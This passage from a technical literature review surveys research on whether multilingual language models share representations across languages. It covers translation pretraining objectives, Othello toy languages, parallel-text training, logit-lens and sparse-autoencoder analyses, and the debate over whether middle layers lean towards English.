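To look for a cause inside the models, Ji and colleagues compared representations using CKA on 80 news items. The language models represented different languages more similarly than the translation models did. But the vectors have about a thousand coordinates, and with so few items even unrelated vectors can get a high CKA. They also measured how strongly the weight matrices stretch their inputs. In one matrix of the top encoder layer, the total stretch was 90 in mBART and between 99 and 116 in the continued models. They hypothesise that training on translation spreads the vectors out, which makes sentences easier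 for the decoder to tell apart but may hinder other tasks. However, they found no strong connection between the similarity of representations and the task scores.

### Comparing objectives on the same text

In *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained five models from scratch on the same documents in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. All had the same tokeniser, number of layers and vector size. Two were encoder-decoders, one trained to translate and the other to reconstruct damaged text. The other three were single networks, one trained to fill gaps, one to predict the next token, and one to predict the next token in a sentence followed by its translation.

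Among the encoder-decoders, training on translation gave the best results on every task in every language. The table shows XNLI accuracy when the researchers froze the model and trained only a classifier.

| Objective | English | Spanish | French | Chinese | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, translation | 60.5 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| Encoder-decoder, reconstruction | 48.6 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 38.8 | 48.3 | 45.1 |
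| Single network, gap-filling | 45.6 | 44.5 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.6 |

Translated text did not help the single networks in the same way. In English, the model trained to predict translations scored 38.4% on this test, while the one trained on ordinary next-token prediction scored 42.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best objective depends on the architecture, and suggest that a model can take advantage of translations only if separate networks handle the source and the target.

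The experiment controls the training data better than Ji and colleagues' comparison, but it does not measure transfer, because the researchers trained and tested each classifier in the same language. The translation model's scores differ by 1.5 points across six languages, compared with 10.5 for the reconstruction model. We would expect similar scores from an encoder that represents the languages alike, but an encoder that processes each language separately and equally well could also produce them.

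The results after adjusting the whole network are less clear. The translation model scored 53.7% in Chinese, compared with 59.0% when its parameters were frozen. Adjusting the whole network usually helps, so the settings, which were the same for every model and task, may have suited some models badly. Li and colleagues trained each model only once and call their evidence tentative.

### Alignment without transfer in a board game

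It is hard to check with natural languages whether aligned representations are enough for transfer, so Hua, Yun and Pavlick (*mOthello*, 2024) used the board game Othello. They invented languages that describe the same games with different tokens, and trained small autoregressive models to predict the next legal move in the language of the input. They trained a probe to reconstruct the board from the model's vectors in one language and tested it on the vectors from another.

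The table shows the share of the 64 squares that the probe reconstructed correctly in the second language. One language always had a single token per move, and the other took one of three forms.

| Shared tokens | One token per move | One to three tokens per move | Separate row and column tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

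The representations did not align without shared tokens, which was also true in Doshi and colleagues' small models. Four shared tokens were enough to align the representations almost perfectly, even when the languages expressed moves differently. Two languages with no tokens in common also aligned if each shared some with a third language.

The researchers tested transfer by first training models only on games with the same three opening moves, which left room for improvement. They then continued training in one language on games with any opening, and measured how well the models predicted moves in the other language. With eight shared tokens, the representations were well aligned, but performance in the other language fell.

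Transfer appeared when Hua and colleagues trained models to read either language but always predict moves in a single third set of tokens. The representations aligned, and further training in one language also improved predictions in the other. Both languages improved equally when each move was one token, but transfer was somewhat weaker with the more complex languages.

The failure with shared tokens may come from the last step, where the model turns its vectors into tokens. Further training in one language adjusts this step for that language's tokens, which may not help the model choose tokens in the other. A test such as XNLI avoids this problem because its three answers are the same in every language. The result is therefore more relevant to generating text than to classifying it.

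Training a model to translate many languages into English resembles the Othello setup in which all languages share an output, but the version of mBART trained this way transferred slightly worse on XNLI than the original. Othello is also much simpler than natural language, since each artificial language has fewer than 180 tokens and its moves correspond exactly to those in the others. Hua and colleagues point out that in natural text it is hard to say what a language-neutral next token would be.

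### Mixing languages without a translation objective

Doshi and colleagues' probes transferred only when some training sentences mixed two languages. Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, tested several ways of mixing languages. They generated 100 million words of English dialogue between parents and children, translated it into Spanish, Chinese and Dutch, and trained models with 124 million parameters. In some conditions, each speaker used one language, or each dialogue was in a randomly chosen language. In others, the language changed between or within sentences. Because they were studying bilingual learning, they trained the models only to predict the next token, with no translation objective.

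The way the languages were mixed made little difference to scores on tests of grammar and word meaning. Bilingual models did about as well in English as models that saw only the English half of the data, and they also learned the second language. But changing language within a dialogue made ordinary text harder to predict. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 6.0 in Chinese when each dialogue was in one language, 16.6 when the language changed within sentences and 23.9 when it changed between sentences.

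Maps of the token vectors showed English and Spanish tokens more thoroughly mixed when the languages alternated more finely, but the maps cover only the vectors that enter the first layer. Zeng and colleagues also compared the similarity of words across languages and again found little difference between conditions. They did not test whether a skill learned in one language transfers to the other, so their results don't show whether mixing helps in the way Doshi and colleagues found.

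### Parallel text in larger autoregressive models

An autoregressive model can learn from translations without a new objective if its training text places sentences next to their translations. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, tested this with a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on up to 167 billion tokens, mostly English. For most versions of the model, they replaced a small part of this text with 4.5 billion tokens of English paired with Chinese or Indonesian.

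The table shows translation quality, measured by BLEU, with five examples in the prompt. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the output shares more word sequences with a human translation.

| Added text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chinese and Indonesian sentences only | 2.5 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
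| Both halves, but not side by side | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Pairs side by side, at the start | 25.4 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| Pairs side by side, throughout | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |
| Pairs side by side, at the end | 41.5 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 15.2 |

The third and fifth rows give the cleanest comparison. Both models received the same sentences, spread throughout training, and differed only in whether each sentence appeared next to its translation. Placing them together raised the English-to-Indonesian score from 3.3 to 31.8, so pairing the translations mattered far more than adding the text.

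The benefit also depended on when the model saw the translation pairs. When they came first, the model lost its ability to translate once it moved on to other text. The table doesn't show this loss because its scores come from the saved version that translated best.

Good translation does not show that a model represents its languages alike. Models whose final stage of training included translation pairs in only one direction scored 44.2 from English to Indonesian without examples in the prompt, but 0.07 from Indonesian to English. The model trained without added pairs scored 1.5 from Indonesian to English. If translation relied only on a shared representation of meaning, we would expect some ability in both directions. The model may instead have learned a one-way mapping, or the final stage of training may have left it unable to write sensible English after an Indonesian sentence.

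Qorib and colleagues also tested common-sense reasoning. When training ended with translation pairs in all directions, the model scored 56.1 in Indonesian and 50.6 in Chinese. With only English-to-Indonesian pairs, it scored 55.3 in Indonesian but 45.9 in Chinese. With only English-to-Chinese pairs, it scored 50.0 in Indonesian and 50.5 in Chinese. Each language gained mainly from pairs that included it, which could reflect more training on that language rather than better transfer from English. The researchers ran each configuration once and did not examine the model's internal representations.

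Ordinary training text can contain translations by accident. Qorib and colleagues looked for Chinese and Indonesian words that occurred near their English translations in such text. The model trained without added translation pairs translated these words correctly more often than other words of similar frequency. They also cite Briakou and colleagues (2023), who found that a large Google model lost its ability to translate between English and languages in non-Latin scripts after they removed such accidental pairs. A large autoregressive model trained on web text is therefore rarely a pure example of monolingual training, which makes the effect of adding parallel text harder to measure.

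*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* examines the representations themselves and finds that parallel data is of limited use for making them shared across languages. Translated text may therefore teach an autoregressive model to translate while adding little to the alignment between languages that the model develops without it.

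## Which layers are shared in models that generate text

Choenni and Shutova based their claim about higher layers on encoders. LASER's encoder doesn't have to produce words because a separate decoder does. An autoregressive model has no separate decoder, so its top layer must produce the vector used to predict the next token, which usually belongs to one language.

As in a masked model, that vector must contain some information about the language, or the model could not predict which of "leave" and "ir" comes next. If the two languages were equally common, a model without this information could do no better than split the probability evenly between the two words, which would add one bit per token to its loss. Training on translations doesn't remove this extra loss, since the model must still predict Spanish tokens when a Spanish sentence follows its English original.

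If an autoregressive model shares representations between languages, we should expect it to do so in its middle layers, because the early layers process the tokens of a particular language and the late layers return to representations specific to the output language. The middle layers must still keep information about which language to write in, since each layer passes only its vectors to the next.

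### Resetting the layers of mBERT

mBERT already has part of this profile. Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, replaced the learned parameters of two neighbouring layers with random numbers, trained the whole model on a task in one language, and tested it in that language and in others. If resetting a pair of layers hurts only the other languages, those layers matter for transfer and not for the task itself.

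The table shows the change in score after task training in English, averaged over five runs. Parsing means finding the grammatical relations between words.

| Task | Tested on | Score with no reset | Layers 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | English | 89.0 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Parsing | other languages | 53.2 | −15.8 | −6.5 | −3.4 | −1.5 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
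| Names | English | 83.3 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Names | other languages | 64.2 | −8.3 | −5.1 | −3.1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Transfer depended mostly on the lower layers, and resetting the top four made almost no difference. Resetting the lower layers might have hurt parsing of any unfamiliar text, so the researchers also tested English from other sources. Resetting the two lowest layers lowered the English parser's score by 0.9 points on English literature but by 5.8 points on French translations of its usual test sentences.

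CKA similarity between English and Russian rose up to layer 5 and then fell, both before and after task training. Resetting the lower layers reduced the similarity and the transfer scores.

Muller and colleagues conclude that mBERT consists of a multilingual encoder followed by a language-agnostic predictor. Their claim about the predictor holds only for the tasks they used, in which every language has the same labels, so the upper layers no longer have to choose words after task training. The original model does choose words, and the similarity between its representations of different languages falls after layer 5, which fits a gradual return to one language.

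### Reassembling words from subwords

The early layers also have to combine subwords into words. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this by splitting words that Llama 2 normally reads as one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the vector at the last piece with the model's input vectors for whole words. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, the original word was usually the closest match from about layer 8, and the share of correct matches peaked at over 80% in layer 15.

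Words that always take several tokens have no whole-word vector to compare with, so the researchers inserted the last token's vector into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time, but for 23% of the words it failed with vectors from every layer.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process to particular components of the same model. They compared pairs of split words with one piece in common. For example, po·or and err·or have the same last piece, but the model reassembles the first word well and the second badly. When they copied the output of one early attention layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the vector for "error" moved 53% of the way towards the vector for "poor". For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", copying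 the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the small network that follows it moved the vector 53% of the way. Attention therefore brings information about the first piece to the last one, and the small network combines the two.

A word split into three pieces took about three more layers to reassemble than a word split into two, and each further piece added less than one layer. Across twelve models, reassembly took place mostly in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. All the words tested were English.

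Languages that a tokeniser cuts into more pieces may therefore reach the shared layers later. This would explain why translations became similar earlier in von Rad and colleagues' models when the second language had more vocabulary. Some direct evidence comes from Arabic. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models with a tokeniser built from equal amounts of text in five languages. The tokeniser still cut many Arabic words into small fragments, and the model's layers up to the third mainly reassembled them.

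### The middle layers of Llama 2

Researchers often use the logit lens to find out what an autoregressive model represents in its middle layers. It applies the model's final prediction step to an earlier layer by taking the dot product of that layer's vector with the output vector of each vocabulary entry. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied this to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They needed prompts with one obvious next word in a recognisable language, so they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. The model had to translate a word into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

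In one prompt, the model had to translate French "fleur" into Chinese. The final layer correctly gave "花", but the middle layers gave "flower", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The 80-layer model went through three phases when translating into Chinese.

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Most probable version of the word | Alignment with output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | neither | about 20% |
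| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to about 30% |

The last column shows how closely the layer's vectors align with the output vectors, relative to how closely the output vectors align with each other. The low figure for the middle layers means most of these vectors' content has no direct effect on the next-token prediction, so the logit lens cannot detect it.

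Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English. They reject the account in which the model translates into English, works in English and translates back. The lens can exaggerate how much closer the concepts are to English. If a vector's dot product with "flower" is only 3 higher than with "花", the English word gets about 20 times the probability.

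Tokenisation may contribute to the lean towards English. When the model only had to repeat a word, the detour through English was weaker for Chinese than for German, French and Russian. Every Chinese test word was a single token, compared with between 13% and 55% of the test words in the other three languages. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour is smaller where a language has its own whole-word tokens, but they did not test this by varying the tokeniser.

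### The semantic hub and the dominant language

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that this pattern is general. They hypothesised that a model represents inputs with the same meaning close together in a shared space, whatever their language, and that this space lies closest to the output vectors of the language that dominated training.

For the first part, they took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and computed the cosine between each pair at every layer. They then subtracted the average cosine between non-matching sentences. Translations were more similar than non-matching sentences in all four models, including BLOOM, which has no dominant language. The difference was clearest in the middle layers.

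For the second part, they gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia texts. From layer 17 to layer 31, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word. They then estimated which language was most visible at each layer for 10,000 sentences. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) makes a similar comparison with models trained on Japanese.

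| Model | Main training languages | Language most visible in the middle layers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | English | English, even for Chinese text | Wu, Yu and colleagues |
| Baichuan-2 | Chinese | Chinese, even for English text | Wu, Yu and colleagues |
| BLOOM | 46 languages, fairly balanced | none clearly | Wu, Yu and colleagues |
| LLM-jp | English and Japanese | Japanese, when repeating or completing Japanese text | *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* |

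The middle layers therefore do not lean towards English in every model. BLOOM's result also shows that one part of the hypothesis can hold without the other, because translations were close together in its middle layers although the logit lens mostly showed symbols with no clear meaning.

Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether changing the middle layers affected the output. They subtracted the vector for "Bad" from the vector for "Good" and added the difference to Llama 3's vectors in those layers while it continued Spanish or Chinese texts. Using the English words changed the sentiment about as effectively as using their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, usually without making the text much less fluent.

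### Features shared across languages

A single vector mixes many pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates them by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers can then check whether a feature that responds to plural nouns, for example, does so in several languages.

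Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical features shared across languages in the middle layer of two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya 23. Llama 3's training text was over 90% English, while Aya 23 was designed for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical trait, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe and found the 32 features that influenced it most. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

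Removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the Llama 3 probes' average accuracy to 61%, near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the effect. The two models shared features across languages to about the same extent, which suggests that a model does not need training text balanced across languages to use the same features for grammar in different languages.

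Changing a single feature often altered a translation, for example from present to past tense, usually without affecting other traits. But the researchers had to set features to unnaturally high values, and the output sometimes became nonsense. They also trained the autoencoders mostly on English text, which could favour features that English has. The autoencoders reconstructed other languages well, but that does not rule out this bias.

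*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic researchers published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, traces how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified diagram of every prompt.

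They then altered parts of the computation separately. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made the model produce a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it produce the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. Replacing the language-identifying features in the first few layers changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The swap to synonyms worked only at about four times the features' normal strength, so the features probably account for only part of the computation.

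To test how common such sharing is, the researchers compared the features active in a paragraph with those active in its translation. They divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. If 60 features were active in each text and 40 of them were the same, the score would be 40/80, or 0.5. Relative to the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, the overlap between translations was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. This fits the pattern in BLOOM, whose larger versions share more. It doesn't fit a simple form of the capacity argument, in which larger models have less need to share. The comparison covers only two models, which may differ in training as well as size.

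### Varying the share of English

Commercial models differ in many ways at once, so Harrasse and colleagues varied the language mix themselves by training four 12-layer models, each with 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the training text, depending on the model, and the other four languages shared the rest equally.

They analysed the models with cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but also predict how each feature affects later layers. To measure how multilingual a feature is, they counted the text sequences in each language that activated it and computed

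$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the share of those sequences that are in language $l$. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In every mix, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. A fifth model, trained on equal amounts of the four other languages and no English, followed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Middle layers can therefore be shared without a dominant language. A dominant language may still affect those layers, because the overlap between English features and those of other languages grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English rose.

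Models with only four layers lacked the profile, with all their layers scoring about the same. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the profile appears only above a minimum model size, which would fit K and colleagues' finding that depth helps transfer. But the four-layer models also learned from different text, simple stories translated into all five languages, so depth may not be the only cause.

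A few features near the output were active on at least half of all tokens in one language. Replacing these with the equivalent features of another language made the model much more likely to continue in the second language, although getting exactly the right word usually took further changes. These late features depended on language information from the earliest layers, as we would expect if that information has to pass through the shared middle layers.

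All these models learned by predicting the next token, and none of the comparisons varies the amount of parallel text. The comparisons show how sharing across layers depends on the language mix, but not whether training on translations increases the number of shared middle layers or makes them more language-independent.

### Does the middle lean towards English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the strongest case for English in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They had four large models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before their French equivalents, but no English equivalent appeared for "du" or "le". English equivalents generally appeared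 first more often for nouns and verbs than for function words.

For Mandarin, the share of words with an English stage was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. Aya 23 was trained on the most languages and had the lowest share, but the language mix cannot fully explain the differences between models. Mixtral and Llama 3.1 were both trained on plenty of French and German, yet their shares differed in those languages too.

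Schut and colleagues also added vectors to make the models write about a given topic. Vectors computed from English sentences usually worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the space were neutral, all languages should work about equally well. Wu, Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found English and the text's own language about equally effective for sentiment. The experiments used different models and tasks, and either could explain the difference.

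Several kinds of evidence support a shared space that is not English. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), researchers took vectors from a prompt translating a German word into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a French word with a different meaning into Chinese. By varying the layer, they could examine the concept and the output language separately. Anthropic's researchers found the same separation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but also found that English has a special role. The shared features for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages, which depended more on additional language-specific features. The researchers describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output.

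The disagreement partly comes from the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same vectors in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

- the logit lens
- the tuned lens, which first converts each layer's vectors into the form the last layer expects
- a geometric method, which learns the region that each language's vectors occupy at each layer and estimates which region a new vector belongs to

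On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more weight to English than the geometric method did. The difference was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In layers halfway to three quarters of the way up these models, the logit lens still gave English heavy weight, while the geometric method already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens also favoured the language of the question, but this may be because its conversion is trained to match the final layer, which is already in that language. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

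The methods also gave different results for where the languages mix. According to the geometric method, Llama 2 and Aya 23 mixed their languages soon after the first layers and separated them again from the middle layers onwards. Apertus, the most multilingual of the models, kept them mixed until the late layers, and OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, kept them apart in nearly every layer. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so their study cannot show which method is right.

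The results do not contradict each other, because a vector can be near the region of one language and still give a high probability to the words of another. The logit lens shows which words a vector would produce if the model stopped early, and English words may have an advantage because the model learned their output vectors from far more text. High English probabilities from the logit lens are therefore weak evidence that a model processes other languages in English. Schut and colleagues' steering results are better evidence, because they measure an effect on the model's output.

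*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports another sign of a lean towards English, in models trained to reason step by step. The correct answer became more probable through the layers in much the same way in every language, and vectors for languages with plenty of training text were closest to those for English. But cosine similarity is symmetrical, so it shows that two languages are close without showing whether one has moved towards the other.

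*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) defends a third position, that models work internally in the language of the input. In every language tested, GPT and Gemini answered questions better in the original language than in English translation. This counts against the idea that English is always the best language for a model to work in. However, translating a question can lose information, and accuracy alone does not show what happens in the middle layers.
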